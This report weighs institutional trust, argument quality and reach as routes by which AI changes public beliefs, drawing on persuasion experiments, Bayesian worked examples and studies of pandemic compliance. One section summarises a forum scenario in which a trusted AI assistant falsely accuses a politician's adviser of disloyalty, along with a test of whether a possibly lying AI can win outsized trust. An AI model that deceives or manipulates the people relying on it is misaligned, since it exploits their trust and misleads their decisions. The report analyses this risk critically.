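# Institutional trust and argument quality as sources of AI influence on public beliefs

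## The question and the positions on it

Artificial intelligence can influence what people believe in more than one way. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can persuade people by arguing with them in conversation. It can also write a health agency's notices or summarize the news, and people may accept that text because of where they found it. Researchers and forecasters disagree about which kind of influence would do more to change the beliefs of large numbers of people.

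Arguing changes people's minds, at least in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid online participants to discuss a British policy by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it. Human persuaders, some of them world debating champions, converted between 24% and 34%. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

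When a storm or a burst main may have let germs into the water supply, the utility or the local health agency issues a short notice telling households to boil their tap water before drinking it. According to Canadian Environmental Sustainability Indicators' *Boil water advisories* (2024), authorities typically issue such advisories as a precaution, before any problem with the water occurs. So households usually see nothing that confirms the warning, and hardly any can test their own tap water. *Consumer Response to Boil Water Notifications During Winter Storm Uri* (Day, Islam and colleagues, 2022) found that residents still typically followed the notices issued during the storm, which disrupted power and water across Texas in February 2021. Of those who boiled their water, more than 92% reported boiling it for at least two minutes.

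*A meta-analysis of public compliance to boil water advisories*, which pools 11 articles, puts the median rate of effective compliance at about 68%, after accounting for people who never heard of the advisory and those who slipped up by, for instance, brushing their teeth with tap water. Many people therefore still did what an official text asked, though it gave them very little argument.

The two cases are too different to show that the notice had more influence than the chatbot. The chatbot had to reverse people's existing opinions. The notice called for a small chore that protects the person doing it, and even someone who suspects a false alarm has good reason to boil their water. The chatbot study also measured opinions rather than actions, and the researchers paid participants for the 14 minutes they spent with the chatbot. A proper comparison requires defining some terms.

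### Terms and measures

Argument quality is how strong, relevant and well supported the reasons in a message are, whoever delivers it. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy the audience thinks the sender is. The claim "This vaccine is safe", made without supporting reasons, has the same argument quality from a doctor as from a stranger, but most audiences would find the doctor much more credible.

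Institutional trust is the expectation that a body such as a health agency, court, university or newspaper is competent and acts in good faith. Its great advantage is that it works at a large scale. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust* (2023), points out that getting a loan once required a personal relationship with a banker, but people now deal with banks, brands and governments without knowing anyone inside them. A message that appears to come from such a body, or passes through it, gains borrowed credibility, meaning that people believe it because they already trust the source. The channel is the route by which the message arrives, such as a broadcaster, an official website, a doctor or a chatbot.

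"Persuasion" has a narrower meaning in the academic literature than in ordinary speech. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes it as intentional, non-coercive influence through symbols, typically language. It also divides the features that make language persuasive into content, structure and style. This division matters for experiments because a rewritten message may become more persuasive through its tone or layout, even if its reasons are no stronger. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, which works by deceiving people instead of giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Influence is the broadest of these terms and includes adopting a trusted expert's view without asking why.

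Most experiments on AI persuasion ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they read something or have a conversation. This report calls the points on that scale attitude points. The effect of a conversation is the difference in attitude between people who had it and a control group. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Simon illustrates a 10-point shift with someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. An average shift of 10 points could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

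Some studies instead report shifts in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point shift equals 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers also follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 65th.

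In a preregistered experiment, researchers file their hypotheses, sampling plan and analysis plan before they collect the data, so that they cannot later choose whichever analysis gives a striking result. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their four main studies, but not the follow-up survey they ran months later.

### Belief and behaviour

Compliance means doing what an authority asks, whether or not one finds its reasons convincing. During the pandemic, governments asked it of whole populations, including people who doubted the rules. Many people also agree with a cause but do nothing to support it.

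The best direct evidence that AI can move one without the other comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had 14,779 British adults talk to an AI. It urged some of them to sign one of eight real petitions and chatted with a control group about something neutral. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the persuasive conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points.

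The instructions that changed opinions most, however, did not produce the most signatures. When the researchers told models to pack the conversation with information about the issue, support for the petition rose by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 under other instructions. Signing rose by about 12 percentage points with the information instruction and 13 with the others. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. With only 15 combinations, the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation, but the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, also found no significant correlation. Further analysis by the researchers suggests this is because opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported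 the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

It takes separate evidence to show whether AI changed people's minds, whether it changed what they did, and how long any change lasted. Five to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Three positions

According to the argument position, influence comes mainly from the reasons in the message. A system that produces better reasons, or more of them, will change more minds, and the named source matters little. On this view, even false reasons can persuade if the audience finds them good.

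On the credibility position, most people cannot check most claims and don't try to. They decide whom to believe, then accept what those sources tell them. Beth Barnes took this view of strong AI persuasion in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). In Barnes's test for "highly competent persuasion", a person talks to an AI for as long as they like, after a warning that it may be lying. The AI passes if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it more than other sources of information for the next few days. No particular belief has to change during the conversation, since the person's beliefs can change later if they keep coming back for advice.

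*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a forum post from early 2026, describes a busy politician whose AI assistant has repeatedly been right. The assistant then falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal, in the same helpful tone it uses for true claims, and the politician acts on it. In the comments, the post's author says the AI may not need to be that good at persuasion, because the politician already trusts it. A critic there accepts much of the danger but argues that the story describes the temptation to defer to a competent adviser, and that calling this persuasion draws attention to the wrong problem. The critic has a point, because if deference is the mechanism, measuring how well a model argues will reveal little about the risk.

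The reach position is that institutional trust and argument quality both matter less than attention, which is scarce. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AIs persuade people in studies because the subjects have volunteered to listen, and that the same ability has had little visible effect outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues, who have some of the strongest evidence for AI's persuasive skill, concede part of this. They note that across digital content, exposure varies far more than the persuasive effect of each exposure.

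The positions come apart when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest still.

| | Same message, different source | Same source, better or worse reasons | Same source and message, more or less exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument position | Little change | Large change | More change only if people take in more of the reasons |
| Credibility position | Large change | Little change, provided people trust the source | Large change for a trusted source, little for a distrusted one |
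| Reach position | Small change next to that from exposure | Small change next to that from exposure | Large change in the total |

Each position could turn out to be false. The credibility position is in doubt if an anonymous text changes people's beliefs as much as the same text under a health agency's logo. The argument position is in doubt if weak reasons persuade people as much as strong ones. The reach position fails if campaigns with similar audiences get very different results depending on who speaks or what they say.

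A little arithmetic shows why the reach position is more than a truism. To a rough approximation,

total influence = people reached × share who pay attention × average shift among those who do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superb chatbot shifts the 10,000 people who complete a conversation by 12 points each, for a total of 120,000 person-points. A dull broadcast that shifts two million attentive people by one point each produces two million. Total influence is the shift per person multiplied by the number of people, so neither factor alone causes it, just as neither length nor width alone determines a field's area. Researchers can still ask which factor varies most from case to case, and which one an AI system would change.

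Trust complicates the sum because it can enter more than one term. People open a letter from their bank and throw away one from a stranger, so a credible sender gains attention before anyone reads the message. An experiment that pays everyone to read to the end removes that advantage, and may find that the sender hardly matters even when it matters a great deal in ordinary life. Content also affects credibility, since a speaker who gives one relevant fact after another starts to look like an expert. Testing one factor in isolation is therefore harder than the table suggests.

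Early attempts to change only the source have given mixed results. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The chatbot then corrected their mistaken beliefs 28% less than in a neutral control group, though most of the effect remained. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) found that a model's apparent nationality made no difference to how persuasive it was. People seem to care about only some facts about a source, which rules out the simplest versions of both the argument and the credibility positions.

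The finding that 48% of opponents changed sides after talking to an AI gives only limited support to the argument position, because the participants had agreed to pay attention and did not know who or what was writing to them. Tadepalli adds that subjects in such studies treat the AI as a trusted source by default. If so, the experiments never tested the AI on people who had reason to doubt it or other things to do.

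### Where the worry came from

Concern about persuasive AI is older than ChatGPT. In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, posted the essay *Persuasion Tools* on the forum LessWrong. It lists six kinds of tool that might improve: software that tests and targets propaganda, feeds that choose what people see, chatbots, "coaches" that advise a human persuader, drugs that make people suggestible, and trick inputs that hijack the listener (which Kokotajlo thought might work on AIs but presumably not on humans). Only the chatbots and coaches work mainly by talking well.

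Kokotajlo expected progress to be slow, defences to improve too, and public reasoning to worsen moderately as a result. He still gave a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

The essay also contains an early version of the credibility position. It opens with a prediction by another forum writer, Wei Dai, of machines that can produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. It also includes a remark by a user called Benquo, who asks whether most people already live in that world. For them, taking arguments at face value would be "a security vulnerability", and the sensible policy would be to ignore the arguments and look for hard-to-fake signs of whose side the speaker is on. Kokotajlo thought a case could be made that people have lived this way, to some extent, for millennia.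 If that is right, the positions are not independent, because every improvement in machine argument gives people another reason to stop listening to arguments. The argument position could then be true of the first audiences to meet such a machine and false of later ones.

The idea reached a much wider public on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported the remark for Fox News a week later. The ability to change minds far better than the best human persuaders is now often called superpersuasion. In the post, Altman did not give a way to measure this ability or say whether it would come from the AI's arguments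 or from people's trust in the AI.

By 2025, Altman's worry had shifted to accidental persuasion. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that users consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, which he found odd for software that makes things up. Altman cited no survey for this claim, which flatters the company he runs. He now feared that the whole world would talk to one model and that the model, with no intention behind it, "subtly convinces you of something". Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade. That is a fair answer to Altman's 2023 forecast, but it has less force against the later worry, in which nobody is trying to win an argument and users choose to come back every day.

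## How source credibility and argument quality combine

Someone who hears a claim can judge it by who is making it and by the reasons they give. Probability theory gives a rule for combining the two. People often depart from this rule, but it shows how much weight each deserves and why a good argument sometimes deserves no more weight than the speaker's word.

### The Bayesian rule

The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. When a message arrives,

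posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the hearer's odds that the claim is true before getting the message, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this message if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose a householder thinks there is a 20% chance that a water pipe is made of lead, and a plumber who is right about pipes 95% of the time says it is. The plumber would call 95% of lead pipes lead, but also 5% of other pipes, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 4.75, which is a probability of 83%. If a neighbour who is right 60% of the time says the same thing, the ratio is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and the probability rises only to 27%. If the neighbour decides by tossing a coin, the ratio is 1 and the householder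 should stay at 20%.

Now the speaker adds an argument that lead is soft, so scratching a lead pipe with a coin should expose silvery metal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of lead pipes and 10% of other pipes show silver when scratched. If the householder sees silver, the odds that the pipe is lead rise by a factor of 8, whoever suggested the test. A householder who listened to the neighbour goes from 27% to 75%, and one who listened to the plumber goes from 83% to 97%. The gap between the two sources shrinks from about 55 percentage points to 22. Even an anonymous leaflet with no credibility of its own would take the householder to 67% by describing the test.

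(Multiplying the ratios assumes that the speaker's opinion and the test are independent evidence. If the plumber formed an opinion by scratching the pipe, the householder would be counting the same scratch twice.)

Things change if the householder cannot do the test. Suppose the pipe is behind a wall, and a salesperson for a pipe-replacement firm reports having scratched it and seen silver. If 60% of such salespeople report honestly and the rest report silver whatever they saw, the likelihood ratio is

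(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.88 / 0.46 ≈ 1.9.

The householder should now raise their estimate from 20% to only 32%. The same argument has lost most of its force because it relies on the salesperson's honesty. Most arguments about public affairs also rely on trust in the speaker, because few people can check a crime rate, a trade figure or the result of a vaccine trial unaided. Some of what experiments count as the effect of good arguments therefore depends on the audience finding the speaker credible enough to believe the facts.

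People use both source credibility and argument quality when they judge a message. Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, tested a Bayesian model on 232 professionals, who read emails in which one marketing agency employee asks another for advice. The researchers varied how helpful and knowledgeable the adviser was, and whether the advice came with evidence such as statistics or only personal opinion. Before and after reading each exchange, participants estimated the chance that the first employee would follow the advice. A reliable adviser increased the change in their estimates by about 21 points out of 100, and a strong argument by about 19. A sign-off reading "Edited by ChatGPT" made the emails about 7 points less persuasive but had no detectable effect on how much weight readers gave the adviser or the argument.

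The near tie between source and argument depends on the materials used, so it does not show that the two matter equally in general. The researchers had picked these materials in a pilot study, where good versions had to score above 70 out of 100 and bad ones below 30. With a milder contrast between the advisers, the argument would have mattered more. Any experiment that compares the two factors has this problem, because its result depends on how much the experimenter makes the sources differ and how much the arguments differ. Participants were also predicting someone else's decision, which may differ from what would have convinced them.

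### Newspaper endorsements

An expert source can still be uninformative if it would have said the same thing whatever the facts. Newspaper endorsements show this outside the laboratory. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2011) used daily surveys of new samples of American voters during the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns. They compared the voting intentions of readers surveyed before their newspaper endorsed a candidate with those of readers surveyed afterwards. Endorsements won votes, but surprising ones won more. An endorsement of the Democrat moved readers less when it came from a left-leaning paper than from a neutral or right-leaning one.

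How much a newspaper's endorsement should change readers' minds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the paper is to endorse a candidate when he is the better one than when he is the worse one. Suppose a left-leaning paper would endorse the Democrat 95% of the time if he were better and 85% of the time if he were worse. The ratio is about 1.1, so its endorsement should hardly change anyone's mind. If a right-leaning paper would endorse him 30% of the time if he were better and 5% of the time if he were worse, the ratio is 6. Readers may trust the left-leaning paper more in every other respect and still learn little from its endorsement.

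This is good evidence for the credibility position because it comes from real voters who chose their own reading, but it is weaker than an experiment. A newspaper that breaks with its usual party may write a more careful editorial, and other media may report the surprise, so part of the extra effect could come from better arguments or wider attention. The result also makes it harder to treat institutional trust as a fixed quantity that helps every message equally, since how much a source can persuade depends on what its audience expected it to say.

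### When people weigh the arguments

Evaluating arguments takes effort, which Bayes' theorem leaves out. Around 1980, psychologists developed dual-process theories of persuasion, which hold that people sometimes think through a message's reasons and sometimes take a shortcut. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo call careful thought about the arguments the central route to persuasion, and reliance on cues such as the speaker's expertise the peripheral route. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) makes much the same distinction. Heuristics are rules of thumb, such as the rule that experts are usually right, or the machine heuristic, that machines are more objective and accurate than people. Chaiken reasoned that people would rely on these shortcuts when little depends on being right, because shortcuts save effort but lead to more mistakes.

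Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, ran the best-known test of this idea. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that they were rating recordings for broadcast quality. Each recording argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate. The researchers varied three things:

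- **Involvement.** Half the students heard that the policy might begin the next year, when it could affect them, and half that it would begin in 10 years.
- **Source expertise.** The researchers attributed the recording either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor.
- **Argument quality.** The strong version offered evidence, for example that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author's who had taken the exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

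Both versions had eight arguments and were equally long, and the same man read both. The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam on a standardized scale, where higher scores are more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
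| Exam in 10 years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Exam in 10 years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam might affect, strong arguments raised the average score by about 1.1 and an expert source by about 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments raised it by about 0.3 and an expert source by about 0.7. These results support the argument position for the first group and the credibility position for the second.

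The experiment had only about 18 students in each cell, and the evidence that involvement reduced the effect of expertise was barely statistically significant. The arguments also differed more than the sources did. On an 11-point scale, students rated the strong arguments 4.4 points better than the weak ones, but rated the Carnegie Commission only 1.1 points more qualified than the high school class. A source with more authority, or an openly untrustworthy one, might have influenced involved students too. Only the two groups of involved students who heard strong arguments, one group for each source, were significantly more favourable to the exam than students who had heard nothing. Uninvolved students favoured the exam more when the source was expert, but the experiment did not establish that the expert source made them more favourable than hearing nothing would have.

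Strong arguments also made the speaker seem more expert. Students who heard them rated his qualifications at 7.6, compared with 4.9 among those who heard weak arguments, a larger difference than the Carnegie name produced. An unknown speaker with good arguments can therefore gain credibility while talking, and researchers who measured trust afterward would find the audience relying on a source it trusts.

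Chaiken's own experiment produced a similar pattern. Students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised undergraduates or called them irresponsible and immature, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, regardless of whether they liked the speaker. Those who expected to discuss something else were more persuaded by the likable speaker, regardless of the number of arguments.

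Petty and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this design. A reader can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them, and may conclude from the number alone that its case is probably right. The number of arguments would then be one more cue. The objection is also relevant to chatbots that persuade through high information density, meaning many checkable factual claims in a message. These messages may work because people weigh the facts or because the quantity impresses them.

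If dual-process theory is right, researchers' choice of topics may have affected their results. Petty and colleagues suggest that many studies found large source effects because researchers habitually used topics that meant little to participants. Recent AI experiments may have the opposite bias, because they pay people to discuss one policy for several minutes. That is probably more thought than most people give to most policies in a normal week, so it increases the influence of arguments relative to sources. Ordinary news reading is closer to the case of the exam in 10 years' time, which had little bearing on the participants.

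Later work has narrowed the theory. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 data sets with about 4,500 participants and found that credible sources were more persuasive than non-credible ones by about 0.4 standard deviations immediately after the message. The advantage was greatest, at 0.75, when people had neither an existing opinion on the topic nor much knowledge of it. When people already had an opinion, the effect was smaller, and how much they knew made no significant difference to it. Kumkale and colleagues conclude that people rely on the source when they have nothing better to base a judgment on.

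These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical label. Kumkale and colleagues included only studies in which participants had noticed the difference in credibility, and left out two reports in which people rated the supposedly dubious source as highly as the credible one. That is reasonable for testing what credibility does once people perceive it. But when an institution, or an impostor using its name, puts that name on a message, the audience also includes readers who don't notice the name or don't care about it.

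On this evidence, a trusted source should have the most influence on new questions, such as an unfamiliar disease or proposal, and the least on issues where people took sides long ago.

### How the effect changes over time

The advantage of a credible source may not last. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had Yale students read four short articles, each on a different current topic, and varied the source named at the end of each. An article about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. About 94% of students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, while about 1% considered *Pravda* trustworthy. The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

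Students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% of quiz questions correctly after articles from credible sources and 82% after the others. But credible sources changed more opinions. The share of students who moved towards an article's position, minus the share who moved away from it, was 23.0% for credible sources and 6.6% for the others. The effect also varied greatly by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36% for the credible source and zero for the other, while on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

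The source also affected how good the arguments seemed. Students who already agreed with an article considered its conclusion justified by the facts 72% of the time when the source was credible and 51% when it was not. Among students who had disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50% and 37%. Audience ratings are therefore an unreliable measure of an argument's quality.

Four weeks later, the net change had fallen to about 12% for credible sources and risen to about 14% for less credible ones. The rise is an example of the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive with time. Hovland and Weiss proposed that people remember what they read but stop connecting it with who wrote it, so they no longer have a reason to reject it.

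If so, a reminder should bring the difference back. Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland tested this in 1953, and Kumkale and colleagues include their data. At first the credible source had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the advantage was 0.75 among people reminded of the source and 0.02 among the others. This is only one small study, but it suggests that a source people see repeatedly, such as an official website they return to, can keep an advantage that a single article loses.

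*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) described the sleeper effect as notoriously difficult to obtain or replicate. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. When a message came from a credible source, agreement with it fell by about 0.2 standard deviations between the first and second measurements. When people had a reason to distrust the message, agreement rose by 0.08, but it rose by the same amount among people who had never received a message. So on average, messages from distrusted sources did not become more persuasive, and credible sources lost only part of their advantage. In the largely overlapping set of studies that Kumkale and colleagues pooled, that advantage fell from about 0.4 standard deviations to about 0.2 after roughly two weeks.

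Agreement rose reliably only when people were able and motivated to think about the message and learned of the reason for distrust after reading it. The increase was then about 0.25 standard deviations. When the warning came first, there was no reliable increase. This is a concern for anyone who plans to correct false messages after people have read them, because that timing meets one of the conditions for the sleeper effect.

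Kumkale and Albarracín also report, only in a footnote, that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no named source. They presume that readers took unattributed messages to be credible. If so, naming a source in these experiments mattered mainly when the source lacked credibility, which made the message less persuasive. This supports Tadepalli's suspicion that participants in AI studies trust the chatbot by default. But readers in the older studies got their texts from a researcher in a classroom or laboratory, which is a kind of endorsement. An anonymous message on a phone has no such endorsement, so a trusted name might add much more to its persuasiveness.

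### When a credible source makes little difference

Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of this research in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004). The more credible source is generally more persuasive in studies that vary only the source, but studies that also vary other factors show that credibility can sometimes be a liability. For example, in *The Persuasive Effect of Source Credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978), people who already favoured a consumer-protection bill supported it more strongly after hearing from a moderately credible advocate than from a highly credible one. The researchers' explanation is that supporters relax when they trust the advocate to make their case, but think up their own arguments when they doubt the advocate.

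Under Bayes' theorem, a more reliable source should never be less convincing if the hearer only receives evidence. It can be less convincing only because hearers also generate arguments, and the source influences how many they generate and for which side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* gives a recent example of people arguing against the source. Participants who received the strongest warning that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party wrote more in the conversation and argued more. If they had been using the warning as a shortcut, they would probably have put in less effort.

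The strongest evidence against the credibility position comes from political advertising. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch campaign advertisements or an unrelated commercial, then asked them about the candidates. The advertisements moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by less than one percentage point. The effects were similar whether the candidate's own campaign or an outside group had paid for the advertisement.

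This study's size and realism make it hard to dismiss, but it tested a narrow range of sources. The senders were candidates and the groups that support them, and viewers know they all want to win. None resembled a family doctor, or a newspaper breaking with its party. By the logic of the newspaper endorsements, every one of these messages has a likelihood ratio near 1. Most viewers also had firm opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and Kumkale and colleagues found that sources matter less under those conditions. Finally, because the average effect is 0.05 points, a sender twice as effective as the average gains only another 0.05.

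The study doesn't support the argument position either, because the advertisements' content mattered as little as their sender. It best fits the reach position, because if every advertisement has about the same tiny effect, a campaign can increase its total effect mainly by showing its advertisements to more people.

### Obedience

An authority can also get people to act without changing their beliefs. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told 40 men that they were helping with research on learning. Each man had to give another volunteer an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the voltage each time. The other volunteer was an accomplice who received no shocks. When a man hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat told him to continue. Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling and protesting. Their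 distress suggests that the experimenter had not persuaded them that the shocks were right.

Milgram's later variations suggest that this power came more from the physical presence of someone giving orders than from the name of a famous institution. When he moved the study from Yale to a shabby office building in another town, with no visible connection to the university, 19 of 40 men obeyed fully, down from 26. With so few people, that drop could be chance. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to what an official-looking text can achieve.

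Critics have since questioned the headline figure. Gina Perry, a psychologist who studied the recordings in Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than the published reports implied. Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, also reanalysed an unpublished test from the archive and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to defy the experimenter. Some of the apparent obedience therefore came from people who suspected nobody was getting hurt. They may have trusted Yale not to allow it, in which case institutional trust still contributed to their obedience, but by making them believe the experiment was safe rather than by making them submit to an order.

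*An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling et al., 1966) comes closer to borrowed credibility, because the caller's authority came from a title and a voice. A man the nurses did not know phoned 22 of them on their wards, introduced himself as a doctor, and asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital policy forbade telephone orders of this kind. Twenty-one nurses went to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse.

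The drug's name was made up, however, so the nurses had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the order, and they had little chance to discuss it with anyone. Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, repeated the study with an excessive dose of Valium, which nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give it. These nurses also recognized the name of the doctor who phoned, which should have made them more willing to obey, but they now had a way to check the order and most of them used it.

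## Did trust in institutions make people follow pandemic rules?

In spring 2020, many governments told whole populations to stay at home, and within days most people did, though hardly anyone could check the epidemiology behind the rules. This could be strong evidence for the credibility position, that trust moves people more than argument does, if people obeyed because they trusted the institutions that issued the rules.

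Public figures drew at least the first of these conclusions. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* headline, "COVID is less deadly where there is trust", and Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, who told Parliament that the "single biggest index" of trust in his government was people's willingness to get vaccinated. Johnson assumed that people got vaccinated because they trusted the government, but that claim needs evidence.

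The conclusion about argument is even weaker. Governments explained their orders in press conferences, with graphs and death tolls, and the news showed overwhelmed hospitals. Nearly everyone was also paying attention, which rarely happens with official advice. The speed of the change is therefore as consistent with the argument and reach positions as with the credibility position. But if trust drove compliance, people who trusted the authorities more should at least have complied more.

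### How closely compliance followed trust

Devine and colleagues pooled 67 studies of how political trust related to people's responses to the pandemic, which contained 426 estimates from about 1.5 million observations. The table gives the average correlations with their 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Correlation with political trust | 95% confidence interval |
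|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the rules | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Vaccination, or willingness to get vaccinated | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.12 |
| Seeing the virus as risky or serious | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.12 |

Trust in government is weakly linked to compliance. If half of a population trusted its government and half complied with the rules, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 56% of the trusting half complied, compared with 44% of the other half. Trust is more strongly linked to belief in conspiracy theories, but partly because many of these theories accuse the government of a plot, so people who believe them can hardly trust it.

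The correlation between trust and compliance also varied widely by region. It was 0.34 in North America and 0.15 in Europe, but close to zero in the other regions. None of the data came from Africa.

A later review, *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* (2026), covers 151 studies from 62 countries and reports that 42% of them did not find a clear positive relationship between trust and compliance. Those 63 studies had non-significant, mixed or negative results, so the figure doesn't mean that trust reduced compliance in 42% of cases, or even that it made no difference. Counting studies also gives small ones the same weight as large ones. If the true correlation is 0.11, a study needs about 650 participants to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and many smaller studies would miss it. Both reviews are therefore consistent with a relationship that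 is weak on average and stronger in some settings than in others.

The PsyCorona project surveyed 23,733 people in 23 countries in April and May 2020, asking about hand-washing, avoiding crowds and self-quarantine. *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers in 75 different ways, so that the result would not depend on one arbitrary choice. In all 75, people who trusted their government more reported more of these behaviours. In the median analysis, people who were one standard deviation higher in trust scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on healthy behaviour. The figure was 0.21 without adjusting for other differences between people, and about 0.12 after adjusting for factors such as religion, financial strain and how well informed people felt.

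In a model that included both, feeling well informed about COVID-19 predicted healthy behaviour as strongly as trust did, with coefficients of about 0.21 each. This gives the argument position some support, though people can feel well informed without having weighed any reasons.

However, people in more trusting countries did not clearly report more of the three behaviours. This does not fit well with the popular claim that trust explains why some countries did better than others. Trust and behaviour can be linked among individuals within a country without being linked across countries, because countries also differ in their outbreaks, laws and customs.

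Han and colleagues also followed 7,785 people for up to five months. Healthy behaviour declined over that time, but more slowly among people who started with more trust. This is better evidence than a single survey because trust was measured before the decline. However, trusting people may differ from others in ways that also help them keep up healthy behaviour, and the difference in the rate of decline was not statistically significant in high-income countries.

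### Which institutions people trusted

These surveys measure several kinds of trust, which relate differently to vaccination and compliance. Devine and colleagues found that trust in public health authorities had a correlation of 0.18 with vaccination but only 0.06 with compliance, which was not statistically significant. Trust in government correlated more strongly with compliance (0.12) than with vaccination (0.07). One plausible reason is that people expect health departments to answer medical questions such as whether to get a vaccine, while a lockdown is a government order.

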